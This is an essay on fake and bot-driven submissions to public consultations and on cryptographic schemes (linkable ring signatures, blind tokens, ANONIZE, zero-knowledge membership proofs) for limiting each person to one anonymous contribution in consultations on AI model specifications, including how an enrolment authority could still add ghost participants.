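In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on repealing net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and an unidentified source sent another 1.6 million on the same side. On the other side, an industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. Its internal documents described the aim as giving the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

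The industry group's contractors copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had agreed to take part. One contractor used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines. Asking commenters for a name and address therefore gave little protection, because the fake comments used real people's details.

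A 2023 British government consultation on youth vaping and a "smokefree generation" had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It received 118,756 responses, and the health department identified 90,835 of them, or 76%, as coming from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Once the department removed them, four out of five remaining respondents supported the restrictions, which reversed the apparent balance of opinion.

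These bots were crude. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that none of them wrote any text and that all but two answered exactly three questions. Such uniform responses are easy to notice, but a language model could give each fake respondent different answers and a plausible explanation for them.

AI may have written many of the comments that a California air-quality regulator received in 2025, when it was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The regulator usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but this time more than 20,000 objections came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The platform offers AI help with writing individual letters, which are harder to recognise as a campaign than copies of one form letter, but the company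 did not explain how it had used AI in this case. The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the messages.

The board rejected the fees seven to five. People inside the agency believed the emails had influenced the decision, though the board also faced a federal prosecutor's threat of legal action and opposition from almost 40 local governments. Canary Media reported that environmental and health campaigners later pressed officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

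Recruited samples are not entirely safe either. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions survey companies use to catch bots and careless respondents. OpenAI and Anthropic recruited participants for their online exercises, so they depended on a recruiter's ability to tell people from software.

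### A simulated attack on a public constitution

These cases involve government rules, but in *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a process much closer to a consultation on a model specification. They propose that the public help write and revise the constitution of a national AI model, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose provisions and contest existing ones, and a committee of citizens and model developers would decide. If people still disagreed about a provision after discussion, the constitution would record the minority's wording beside the main text.

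The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers hold half the committee's seats and always act in good faith. A lottery among the citizens fills the other half. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose a provision and 50 review existing ones. Each provision is either harmful or harmless, and committee members vote on which it is. Honest members judge correctly 85% of the time, while bad actors vote the wrong way 95% of the time. A provision needs half the votes to pass.

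The bad actors use one of two strategies. In a capture attack, 90% of their proposals are harmful, compared with 5% of honest citizens' proposals. In a dilution attack, they propose mostly harmless provisions but claim that every provision they review is really disputed, so that the committee wastes time on false claims. Beltoft and colleagues also tested an even mixture of the two.

Their main measure is effective alignment, the share of adopted provisions that are not harmful. A run passes if this share is at least 90%. They ran each setting 30 times and found the largest proportion of bad actors at which at least 95% of runs passed. That proportion was 55% under capture, 65% under the mixed attack and 80% under dilution.

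The two attacks differ on the other measures. The table averages each attack's figures over every proportion of bad actors from 0% to 100%.

| Measure | No bad actors | Capture | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items still waiting at the end | 465 | 444 | 2,737 |
| Harmless proposals adopted | 77% | 67% | 40% |
| Genuine disagreements recognised | 82% | 83% | 46% |

Dilution works mainly by overloading the committee, which can handle 20 items a round. New proposals alone use all of that capacity, so a backlog builds up even when everyone is honest, and false claims make it far longer. The result for dilution would therefore change if the committee could work faster.

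A short calculation helps to explain the capture result. If a fraction f of citizens are bad actors, the committee has about 25f bad members and 50 − 25f honest ones. A harmful proposal then receives, on average:

0.95 × 25f + 0.15 × (50 − 25f) = 7.5 + 20f votes

It needs 25 votes, which the average reaches only when f is 87.5%. But the lottery sometimes seats a higher proportion of bad actors than the population contains, and that committee then serves for the whole run. With 60% bad actors, the typical run still scored 0.98 for effective alignment, but more than a quarter of runs failed.

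The simulation assumes that each citizen takes part once, so it does not include a Sybil attack. On an open website, one person can open several accounts. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 citizens are bad actors, well within what the process can tolerate. If each opens 14 accounts while everyone else opens one, they control 1,400 of 2,300 accounts, or 61%, which is more than the process tolerated under capture. Proportions this high do occur: fakes made up about 82% of comments in the net-neutrality consultation and 76% of responses in the British one. If the organiser could limit each person to one account, the bad actors' share would stay at 10%.

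Another way to protect the process is to give developers more seats. In the simulation, when developers held 75% of the committee, effective alignment stayed close to 100% however many citizens were bad actors. But this takes power away from the public, and it works only because the simulation assumes every developer acts in good faith. A limit of one account per person would provide some of the same protection without giving the company a permanent majority.

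These thresholds depend on assumed probabilities, and the simulated attackers do not coordinate, although one person running 14 accounts would. Signatures also could not help if most of the real participants wanted a harmful constitution.

### What the signatures offer

A linkable ring signature lets an organiser limit each person to one contribution without learning who holds which view. *ANONIZE*, by Hohenberger, Myers and colleagues, gives two examples of what can go wrong when an organiser holds that information. In 2009 someone stole a Cornell University computer holding personal data on more than 45,000 people. At the University of Virginia, the course review system could reveal who had already submitted a review, and someone could match the order of submissions to the order of the published comments. An AI developer that never holds the link between names and opinions cannot lose it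 to a thief or hand it to a court.

Stronger anonymity may also improve the answers. *CAnonize* (Lonfils, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it makes people answer sensitive questions more truthfully, in some cases by more than ten percentage points.

The signatures also let outsiders, such as newspapers, recount the contributions if the organiser publishes them. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the number of comments displayed on regulations.gov, the US government's website for consultations on federal rules. The form let commenters state how many people an attached file represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test in which they raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another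 proposal when the true number was about 164,000.

A recount also matters when an organiser removes suspected fakes. The British health department may well have identified the bots correctly, but Bot Mutiny reports that researchers could not verify its classification. A published rule that rejects only invalid signatures and repeated tags would leave an AI developer much less room to discard inconvenient comments as the work of bots.

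Finally, the roll's limit on the number of contributors also applies to the organiser. If 10,000 people are on the roll and 4,000 take part, the organiser cannot invent contributions from the other 6,000, because it does not have their private keys.

### How the alternatives compare

Email accounts don't stop people from contributing more than once. They also show the organiser which account sent each comment, and they give outsiders no way to check how many people took part. Commercial survey platforms add cookies or IP address checks, which catch some repeats. But as Lonfils and colleagues point out, the operator usually keeps enough information to link responses to people later, even if the survey does not ask for names.

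Blind-signed tokens offer much better privacy. Each token is a random serial number that the issuer signs digitally without seeing it. With RSA, a long-established signature system, the participant's software picks a serial number m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m × r^e, where e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer checks that the participant is eligible and has not already had a token, then raises the number it received to its private exponent d, which gives m^d × r. The participant's software divides this by r to get m^d, a valid signature on m. (The arithmetic is modular, and real systems hash m first.) The participant later submits the token with a comment, and the organiser accepts each serial number only once.

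The issuer cannot tell which person received which token. For the same reason, nobody else can tell whether a token went to a person at all, so the issuer can secretly sign extra tokens for itself. Suppose again that 10,000 people are eligible and 4,000 take part. The issuer can add 6,000 comments before the total exceeds the number of eligible people. If it has to publish the name of everyone who collects a token, it can still add one comment for each token that somebody collects but never uses.

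With linkable ring signatures, an organiser that wanted 6,000 extra comments would have to add 6,000 extra keys to the published roll. Anyone could see that the roll had 16,000 entries for 10,000 eligible people, though they might not be able to tell which keys were false. This is the strongest reason to prefer the signatures to tokens when participants do not fully trust the organiser.

Several independent organisations could share the token issuer's private key, so that none of them could sign alone. Issuing secret tokens would then require several of them to collude, but outsiders still could not confirm that they had not. Timing is another problem. Hohenberger and colleagues note that someone who collects a token and uses it straight away can be easy to identify, while making everyone wait a day between the two steps is inconvenient. They blame such extra steps for the limited use of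 these systems. Privacy Pass, which websites use to spare visitors from repeatedly proving they are human, also relies on anonymous tokens, but it lets people redeem many of them, so it does not by itself limit each person to one contribution per consultation.

The manager of a group signature scheme can identify the author of any signature. This might suit a company that wants its staff to be anonymous to customers but accountable to management, but in a consultation it would let the manager identify every critic. Ordinary group signatures also do not reveal whether two signatures came from the same member, so detecting repeat contributions requires an added tag or the manager's help. Because people check a group signature against one public key for the whole group, a manager can usually admit a false member without changing anything that outsiders see.

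Anonymous credentials let people prove facts about themselves, such as being over 18 or living in a certain country, without giving their names. They could help an organiser decide who is eligible. But Lonfils and colleagues note that standard credentials do not limit people to one use in each setting, so the organiser would need to add something like a linkage tag.

The closest alternative is a zero-knowledge membership proof. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Semaphore, an open-source protocol from the Ethereum blockchain community, uses one to do much the same job as a linkable ring signature. Each member publishes a value computed from a secret, and the protocol arranges these values in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, represents the whole group. For 100,000 members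 this takes 17 levels.

When a member contributes, their software proves that they know the secret behind one of the values in the tree, without revealing which value. It also publishes a hash of the secret and the consultation's label, and proves that it computed the hash correctly. This hash, called a nullifier in Semaphore, serves as a linkage tag. If the organiser publishes the full list of members, any extra members have to appear on it, just as they would on a roll of public keys.

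Semaphore's proofs are a few hundred bytes long and stay that size as the group grows, so it or a similar system may be more practical for a large consultation. But its short proofs need a setup that relies on a secret, which DualDory avoids. In practice, many people each contribute part of the secret, and the setup is safe if at least one of them destroys their part. Someone who obtained the whole secret could fabricate proofs with any tags they liked, which would bring back the problem of hidden extra contributors.

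The table compares the options when the organiser itself might cheat.

| Method | Catches repeats | Organiser can identify authors | Extra contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email accounts | Poorly | Often | Anyone can create them |
| Blind-signed tokens | Yes | No, if people wait before using them | Issuer can create them secretly |
| Group signatures | Only with an added tag | Yes, through the manager | Manager can usually admit them secretly |
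| Linkable ring signatures | Yes | No | Must appear on the roll |
| Zero-knowledge membership proofs, with a published list | Yes | No | Must appear on the list, if the setup was honest |

Even the better methods still need an anonymous channel such as Tor.

### ANONIZE, the closest precedent

ANONIZE, a system with similar aims that Hohenberger and colleagues published in 2014, lets an organiser choose a list of people and collect one anonymous response from each. Universities have used it for class surveys, and the web browser Brave used it in a scheme for paying online content creators, according to Lonfils and colleagues.

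ANONIZE divides the work between three parties. A registration authority checks people's identities once. A survey authority, which can be anyone, decides who may answer a particular survey. Users then respond to the survey. In a consultation on a model specification, a university or public body might handle registration, and the AI developer could act as the survey authority.

When a user registers, their software picks a secret number s and sends the registration authority a commitment to it, a value that fixes the number without revealing it. The authority signs the commitment together with the user's identity, such as an email address. The user keeps this signature as a credential for every later survey. To open a survey, the survey authority publishes its identifier, v, and a signed list of the identities that may respond. It needs no contact with those people beforehand and can add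 more people later.

When a user responds, their software computes a one-time token from s and v, which in simplified form is g^(1/(s + v)). It also proves in zero knowledge that the registration authority signed the secret s for some identity, that the same identity is on the survey's list, and that the token is correct. A second response from the same user to the same survey has the same token, so the survey authority can either reject it or let it replace the first. Tokens from different surveys cannot be linked to each other. In Lonfils and colleagues' newer version, the software hashes the survey's identifier and raises the result to the power s. This token has the same form as the linkage tag h^x when h comes from a consultation's label.

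Even if the registration authority and the survey authority work together, they cannot tell which honest user on the list gave which response. Users can also check that their own response appears in the published results, that every other response is valid, and that other people really are on the list. The last check guards against an organiser making a survey for just one person to learn what that person thinks. Linkable ring signatures need the same precaution, since an organiser could show one participant a roll on which the organiser controlled all the other keys.

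Hohenberger and colleagues tested ANONIZE on a 2009 desktop computer. Preparing a response took 88 milliseconds and checking one took 122, so one processor core could check a million responses in about 33 hours, and four cores could do it in a little over eight. Creating a survey for a million people took about 42 minutes. With more cautious security settings, preparing a response took about 1.5 seconds and checking one took 2.2, but 20 four-core machines could still check a million responses in under eight hours. The time per response does not depend on the length of the list, unlike in the 2004 ring signature scheme.

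Brave later moved to other methods, partly because of ANONIZE's computing demands and partly because it wanted different features. Lonfils and colleagues' version reduces those demands. On a modern laptop, a full run for one user, from setting up the system to checking the response, took 179 milliseconds, compared with 440 milliseconds for their own implementation of ANONIZE. Their version also sent about 90% less data.

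ANONIZE has a weakness that a published roll of keys would avoid. The survey's list contains identities, but the secret numbers that determine the tokens appear only in the registration authority's signatures. A dishonest authority could sign many secrets for one listed identity, each producing a different token, without changing the list. Participants would stay anonymous, but nobody could be sure that the responses came from different people. A linkable ring signature ties each tag to a key on the roll, so a person with one key there has only one tag, whatever the enrolment authority does in private.

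ANONIZE shows that limiting each person to one anonymous response is practical for a very large group, and that people can take part without understanding the cryptography. It is weaker evidence that participants can do without a trustworthy registrar.

### What critics accept and what they dispute

Critics can accept that fake participation is common and that, with an honest roll, a linkable ring signature catches repeated contributions without identifying the contributors. They can still doubt that AI consultations need it. The evidence of mass fakery comes from government consultations, where the outcome had legal force and an industry had money at stake. In the British case, the health department found the bots with ordinary methods, excluded them, and went ahead with the ban. A developer might reasonably try such methods first. Supporters can answer that those bots were unusually easy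 to catch, and that companies with a commercial interest in what AI models will refuse to do have similar reasons to interfere.

Another objection is that an accurate count achieves little if the developer can ignore it. Beltoft and colleagues call this risk "participation washing" and say that it is hard to prevent through design. They also draw on a scale of citizen participation that classes consultation with no duty to act on the results as tokenism. A public recount would make it harder for a developer to misreport what people said, but it would not oblige the developer to change the specification.

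The signatures also do not show how a contribution was written. Two of the five people who answered the California regulator confirmed that they had sent their messages, though they may have used AI to write them. If they had been enrolled as participants, their signatures would have been valid.

The most serious dispute is about the roll. All the numerical guarantees apply to keys, and they extend to people only if each key belongs to a different eligible person. Publishing the roll shows how many keys there are, but not whether the enrolment authority has added ghost keys, which have no separate person behind them, or left out people whose views it does not want to hear.

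## The case that the enrolment authority defeats the scheme

Critics start with the 2004 paper that introduced these signatures. Liu and colleagues say their voting system has no registration phase, because each voter sends one signed message and does not have to collect a credential from an official before each election. But the system depends on a list of voters' keys. Even if a government publishes that list, somebody has to compile it and check that each person on it exists, is eligible and has only one key. Those checks amount to registration, even though their design places them outside the election.

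Moving them can still save a lot of work. A country that gives every citizen a key pair on an identity card could use one list of keys for many votes. But an AI developer may want to consult people in dozens of countries, and no ready-made list covers them all, so an enrolment authority would have to build one.

Newer systems also rely on an outside check of participants' identities. PLATRS, by Zhang and colleagues, assumes that a certificate authority has already enrolled the members and recorded a legal identity for each key. *TrustRate* (2024) describes a platform for anonymous reviews that uses a related type of ring signature. Inside an organisation, the platform needs a central authority, such as an administrator, to confirm each employee's key. Its open version relies on an existing blockchain network to keep out false identities.

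### Why somebody has to vouch for participants

The best-known argument that no protocol can avoid this problem is in Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper that named the attack. Douceur considers computers that know each other only through network messages. Any of them can create a new identity by generating a key pair. To check whether two identities belong to different parties, a computer can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or rely on identities it has already accepted. Douceur examines how well the last two methods work without the agency.

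Two remote parties can prove that they are different only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a computer can send each identity a random number and ask it to find text that, when hashed with the number, gives a result ending in a certain number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the average work.

Requiring each participant to solve a computational puzzle limits an attacker only by its computing power. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. Suppose an old phone needs a minute to solve the puzzle. Someone who rents 10,000 times as much computing power can present 10,000 identities in that minute. AI developers, which own or rent some of the world's largest computing clusters, could present far more.

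The tests also have to happen at the same time. If people can join whenever they like, an attacker can solve one puzzle, join, and start on the next. In a six-week consultation, a single old phone solving one puzzle a minute could create about 60,000 identities.

Participants could instead vouch for each other, with q existing members confirming that each newcomer is a separate person. Then q attackers who have already joined can vouch for as many false identities as they like. Even a lone attacker with few resources can exploit the rule if members do their checks at different times. With 1,000 honest members and q = 5, the attacker can divide the members into 200 groups of five and present a different identity to each group. Everyone then accepts all 200 identities, because five honest members have vouched for each.

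Douceur concludes that a system could do without an authority only if all participants had nearly equal resources, they all checked every identity simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of attackers. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. Even a process that tolerates 10% of identities being false can tolerate only about 2% of participants being attackers if each attacker can present five identities.

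Douceur's argument is about computers, and people are easier to tell apart because each has only one body. His model leaves out physical contact, and he notes that methods for establishing people's identities online generally depend on some meeting in the physical world. But somebody has to attend that meeting and record the result, and everyone else has to trust that record.

Many systems that seem to have no authority depend on one indirectly. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses. A consultation that allowed one contribution per phone number would similarly rely on phone companies. It could fail if one of them began selling numbers in bulk, without any change to the consultation's own software.

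*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that trusted certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. About half the papers the survey reviewed either recommended trusted certification, following Douceur, or stated the problem without solving it.

### What an outsider would have to check

*Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) defines two properties that let people check an electronic vote for themselves. Individual verifiability lets voters check that the system has collected their own ballots, and universal verifiability lets anyone check that the announced outcome matches the votes in the collected ballots. A public board of signed comments provides both, as long as everyone sees the same board.

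Kremer, Ryan and Smyth (2010), in *Election verifiability in electronic voting protocols*, identified eligibility verifiability as a separate property that earlier work had largely neglected. It means that anyone can check that every counted vote came from a registered voter and that no voter was counted more than once. They found that Helios 2.0 lacked this property, so dishonest administrators could add ballots of their own. A Belgian university with 25,000 eligible voters had used Helios 2.0 to elect its president in 2009.

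Linkable ring signatures do well by this definition. But "registered voter" means anyone whom the registrar has registered. Kremer and colleagues define the property as a test that an observer runs on the ballots and the published list of voters' credentials, and the test takes that list as given. When they apply it to Civitas, another voting system, they have to assume that the registrars create a different credential for each voter. They acknowledge that neither voters nor observers can verify this, and justify the assumption on the grounds that Civitas divides the job among several registrars.

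Other designs depend on similar assumptions. *Electryo, In-person Voting with Transparent Voter Verifiability and Eligibility Verifiability* (2021) offers eligibility verifiability only "assuming an honest ID-card system". *(Universal) Unconditional Verifiability in E-Voting without Trusted Parties* (2016) tries to remove trust from the rest of the count but sets eligibility aside, saying that an unconditional version "seems hard or impossible to achieve".

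To be sure that a consultation had counted people and not just keys, an outsider would have to establish several facts that the signatures do not prove. Every key on the roll would have to belong to a real, eligible person, and nobody could have more than one. Every eligible person who applied would have to be on the roll. Each private key would have to be known only to its owner, and everyone would have to be using the same roll.

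Better record-keeping helps with only part of the problem. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (Fábrega, Cable and colleagues, 2025) describes a public log that lets anyone confirm that a voter database matches its recorded history of changes and that nobody has rewritten that history. The log would show when an entry appeared, but not whether it belonged to a real person. Agrawal, Jhanwar and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls* that auditing a roll requires manual work, such as comparing entries with local records or visiting a neighbourhood. Their design avoids a trusted issuer of voting credentials, but assumes a national identity system already prevents people from having two identities.

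Anonymous signatures also remove a check that many elections have. According to *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021), many jurisdictions publish a list of everyone who cast a ballot, which gives observers some ability to spot votes from people who were ineligible or did not take part. Staff at the California air-quality regulator similarly found false comments by contacting the supposed senders, but with linkable ring signatures they would have had no sender to contact. They could have asked people on the roll whether they had enrolled, but only if the authority revealed who held each key.

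Revealing this carries its own risk. Agrawal and colleagues describe how political parties use public electoral rolls to profile and target voters. An employee of an AI developer, for example, may find it risky to be named on a list of people who wanted a say in how AI models behave, even if nobody can tell what they said.

### Six powers of an enrolment authority

Agrawal and colleagues argue that an attacker may find the electoral roll an easier target than the vote, because registration takes months, involves many officials and is less protected. The table lists six ways in which an enrolment authority could abuse its position in a consultation.

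| Power | What it undermines | Does checking signatures reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ghost keys | The count | No, although the roll gets longer |
| Leaving people out | The count | No |
| Replacing "lost" keys | The count | No |
| Generating members' private keys | The count and anonymity | No |
| Showing people different rolls | The count and anonymity | Only if people compare rolls |
| Filling a ring with known keys | Anonymity | No |

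Some of these problems can arise even if the authority is honest, because a careless one could enrol an outsider's false identities. The contractors behind the fake net-neutrality comments held the names and addresses of millions of real people, and could have used them to enrol false identities with an authority that asked for nothing more.

### Changing the count

A ghost key is the simplest way to cheat. Suppose a developer asks the public whether to keep a clause in its model specification. The authority has enrolled 1,000 people, and 600 of them respond, with 318 (53%) for the clause and 282 against.

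Now suppose the authority also generated 50 key pairs of its own, added the public keys to the roll, and used the private keys to sign 50 responses against the clause. The result becomes 318 for and 332 against. All 650 signatures are valid because each comes from a key on the roll, and all 650 tags are different because each comes from a different private key. A newspaper that downloads the signatures and recounts them will get the same false result. The response rate also looks normal, having risen only from 60% to 62%.

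The authority could have given the opponents a majority of one with 37 ghosts instead of 50. In general, it needs one more ghost than the winning margin to reverse a result, however many people take part.

Supporters can reply that the roll now has 1,050 keys. This would expose the fraud if outsiders knew how many people should be on the roll, as they would in a consultation of a company's 1,000 employees. When anyone may join, outsiders have no such number, so a roll of 1,050 volunteers looks no more suspicious than a roll of 1,000. The main advantage of linkable ring signatures over blind-signed tokens is that extra contributors have to appear on a public list. That advantage is therefore much weaker in an open consultation than in one with a fixed membership.

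Leaving people out can have the same effect. If the authority had turned away 37 of the clause's 318 supporters, the result would have been 281 for and 282 against. Checking the signatures cannot reveal this, because the check uses only the keys on the roll. The authority would have to guess people's opinions in advance, perhaps from their country, language or employer. A developer that enrolled people through its own product accounts could guess much more accurately from their chat histories.

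People left off the roll can at least see that their keys are missing and complain. But Agrawal and colleagues note that corrupt officials can ignore an application without giving the applicant any proof for a public challenge. Officials can also remove people already on a roll and claim to be clearing out ineligible entries. Outsiders then have to choose between the authority's word and the excluded person's.

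Lost keys create a problem even for an honest authority. People break their phones and forget their passwords, so an authority will want to issue replacement keys. But someone who contributed with the old key can contribute again with the new one. The two private keys give different tags, so the duplicate rule doesn't apply. The authority can remove the old key from the roll, but it can't cancel the earlier contribution, because the signature hides which key made it.

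A dishonest authority could invite its allies to report their keys lost. If 37 opponents of the clause each responded with both their old key and its replacement, the result would be 318 for and 319 against. As long as the authority removed each old key when it added the new one, the roll would still have 1,000 keys, and the 637 different tags would look normal. Refusing all replacements while a consultation is open would prevent this, but it would also exclude people who really had lost their keys.

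### Identifying contributors and signing for them

An authority gains much more power if it generates participants' private keys, because it can then calculate every tag and look for it on the public board. For a roll of 100,000 people, at 50 microseconds per calculation, this would take about five seconds. Neither a larger ring nor resistance to quantum computers would prevent this.

The authority could also sign as any participant. In the example of the disputed clause, 400 of the 1,000 enrolled people did not respond. If the authority signed for all of them, it could turn a count of 318 to 282 into 318 to 682 without adding a key to the roll. Every key would belong to a real person, so an auditor who visited all 1,000 would find no invented participants. People who had not taken part would have little reason to check the board for their own tags.

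If the organiser counts each person's latest contribution, the authority could also replace the comments of someone who had taken part with newer versions. That person might notice, but could not prove that the replacement was false, because it would carry a valid signature from their own key.

One practical reason to generate keys centrally is that many people find keys hard to manage. Truderung (2025), in *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems*, describes a design in which a registrar generates each voter's secret signing key, delivers it, and should then delete it, though the registrar may need to keep keys for a while in case it has to deliver them again. Truderung also proposes an easier version in which voters type in a single passcode. In that version, a compromised registrar could cast ballots for voters on its own, unless they also need a separate login method, in which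 case it would have to collude with the voting server. In both versions, long-term privacy depends on the registrar neither keeping the secrets improperly nor revealing them.

*SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025), a voting design based on the European Union's digital identity wallet, gives a similar role to a single trusted verifier. The verifier keeps a register to stop people from getting two credentials and generates a secret for each voter. Participants can keep their private keys from the authority by generating them on their own devices, but if the authority also supplies the software, they must still trust the software not to send the keys back.

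An authority could also show different people different rolls. In the 2004 scheme, the signer's software hashes the roll into the signature, so the signature is valid only for that exact roll. A dishonest authority could send each participant a copy with a unique ghost key. The organiser could then test each contribution's signature against the copies until it found the one that made the signature valid, and so learn who had signed. Other people would find that the signature failed against the official roll, so the organiser would have to keep the signatures private or show different people different boards as well.

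The same trick can exclude people without their knowledge. The authority shows an unwanted participant a roll that includes their key, but publishes one that omits it. The participant sees nothing wrong and signs a comment, which the organiser rejects as invalid. Outsiders who check the signature against the published roll will also find it invalid.

Security proofs often miss attacks of this kind because they assume a perfect bulletin board that looks the same to everyone. *Fixing the Achilles Heel of E-Voting* describes new attacks on three established voting systems, Belenios, Civitas and Helios, that become possible under more realistic assumptions. It identifies a requirement, called final agreement, that everyone must agree on the board's final contents. A consultation likewise needs everyone to agree on the final contents of its roll.

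Finally, the authority can weaken anonymity by filling a ring with keys it controls. If it knows the private keys for t of the n keys in a ring, it can calculate their tags. Any contribution with a different tag must come from one of the other keyholders, so the anonymity set shrinks from n to n − t. In a ring of 1,000 where the authority controls 990 keys, each real participant is hidden among only ten people.

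This is consistent with the schemes' security proofs. Zhang and colleagues' proof, for example, still applies when an attacker controls all but two members of a ring, such as 998 of 1,000, but the attacker then has an even chance of guessing which of the other two signed. Participants can't judge their own risk, because a ghost key looks exactly like a real one.

A few ghosts do little harm to anonymity in a large ring. The 50 ghosts that changed the result in the earlier example would still leave each participant hidden among 1,000 real people. But if participants signed in small rings to save storage, and the authority chose the rings, it could put the same 50 ghosts in a ring with five people it wanted to identify.

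### When one company enrols, collects and decides

The critics' case is strongest when an AI developer enrols the participants, collects their contributions and writes the specification. The developer then has a direct interest in the result and can watch the responses arrive. If enrolment is still open on the last evening, it can work out that it needs 37 more responses against a clause and add that many keys. It also holds the enrolment records and the server logs, which together could identify anyone who contributed without using an anonymising service.

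A developer with this much control still has a reason to cheat, even though it can ignore any result it dislikes. It would have to explain why it had overruled a published majority, and a favourable majority would help it defend its decision. The broadband industry group in the net-neutrality consultation paid for an appearance of public support, although the consultation was not decided by a vote.

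The signatures could make a false result more convincing. Journalists might doubt the developer if it announced that 650 people had responded by email. But if it published 650 valid signatures with different tags and invited everyone to check them, many people would reasonably take this as proof that 650 people had taken part. It would prove only that 650 keys had been used, and the developer would have decided who got them.

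The signatures would still offer some protection against anyone other than the developer. If participants had generated their own keys and used an anonymous channel, a thief who copied the developer's enrolment records could not use them to match names to comments. But much of the argument for linkable ring signatures was that people would not have to trust the organiser, and an organiser that controls enrolment can still invent participants.

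Neither blind-signed tokens nor a survey panel would solve this problem, because the token issuer can give tokens to invented people and the company that recruits the panel can make up respondents. The developer would have to hand enrolment to someone else, or let outsiders inspect it closely enough to find the fake participants.

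## The case that enrolment can be divided, published and audited

Supporters of linkable ring signatures can accept that somebody has to vouch for participants, but they argue that this need not be one organisation acting in private. The blockchain company Parity, whose own system uses ring-based proofs, treats enrolment as a separate engineering problem: cryptography proves that someone belongs to a set, and another process has to ensure that each member is a different person. Supporters argue that participants, outside organisations and auditors can each do part of that process, so that cheating requires more people and leaves more evidence.

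### Keys made on the participant's device

Each participant's phone or computer should generate the key pair and send the authority only the public key. Without the private keys, the authority cannot calculate participants' tags or sign for them.

The authority should ask for proof of possession before adding the key to the roll. It sends the device a random number, the device signs it with the new private key, and the authority checks the signature against the public key. *A Privacy-Preserving Information-Sharing Protocol for Federated Authentication* (Buccafurri and Licciardi, 2025) requires this step before a new user can receive a token. The check stops applicants from enrolling a public key they have copied from someone else, and it catches faulty software before the consultation opens.

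Proof of possession does not rule out a second copy of the private key, and an app supplied by the authority could send the authority a copy. It would be safer for an independent group to write the app and publish its code, and for the consultation to accept keys from other apps too.

Nobody can restore a lost key if only its owner had it. An authority could issue replacements between consultations, when no consultation is open in which the old key could be used.

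*Managing Credible Anonymous Identities in Web 3.0 Services* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines self-generated keys with linkable ring signatures. A user proves that they hold a credential from a trusted issuer and registers a public key made on their own device. The system publishes the key on a blockchain beside a hash of the credential, and rejects any credential already registered. The user then opens an anonymous account by signing as a member of the set of published keys. Trying to open a second account produces the same tag as the first.

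The issuer signed the credential, so it can compute the hash and find out which key each person registered. It still can't tell which account belongs to each person. A consultation built this way would hide from the issuer who wrote each comment, but not who enrolled.

### A roll that stops changing

Publishing the roll in an append-only log makes it hard to show different people different versions. Each new entry includes a hash of everything before it, so altering an old entry changes all the later hashes. Several outside organisations, such as universities and newspapers, keep copies and sign the latest hash. A participant's software can compare the hashes from a few of them and withhold the participant's signature if the hashes differ.

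The authority should also close enrolment and freeze the roll before the first contribution arrives. A developer could then no longer wait until the last evening and add exactly as many ghost keys as it needed. It would have to guess the margin weeks earlier and add enough ghost keys to be safe, and a larger number of them is easier to find.

Many identity systems can't freeze their lists because new members join all the time. The open-source Ethereum prototype described in EthSystems' *Resilient Plural Identity* accepts proofs made against any of the last 1,000 versions of its list. A six-week consultation needs only one version, although people who hear about it too late to enrol can't take part.

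Neither the log nor the freeze removes ghosts that the authority added at the start.

### Sharing the work between organisations

The enroller, the collector of contributions and the AI developer writing the specification should be three different organisations. IPTF, now called EthSystems, similarly lists the credential issuer, the operator of the membership list, the verifier and the auditor as separate roles in private identity systems. If a university enrols people and a newspaper runs the public board, only the university has the names and only the newspaper has the server logs. The AI developer has neither, so it would need help from both to combine them, and from the university to enrol a fake participant.

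The developer is likely to be paying the other two, and an enroller that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the developer. Fixed fees, paid in advance through a body that the developer doesn't control, would reduce this problem.

Enrolment can also be divided among several registrars. Suppose there are n registrars and a key goes on the roll when k of them approve it. Adding a ghost then takes k dishonest registrars, while keeping out an eligible person takes n − k + 1 refusals. With three approvals required out of five, each kind of abuse takes three registrars. If all five had to approve, adding a ghost would take all five, but any single registrar could exclude an eligible person.

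These numbers assume that the registrars check documents separately. Suppose a forged document fools each of five registrars 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a forger gets three approvals less than 1% of the time. But if all five send documents to the same checking company, the forger still succeeds 10% of the time. Independent checks also require each applicant to give personal details to at least three organisations, any of which could lose them.

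### Checking a sample of the roll

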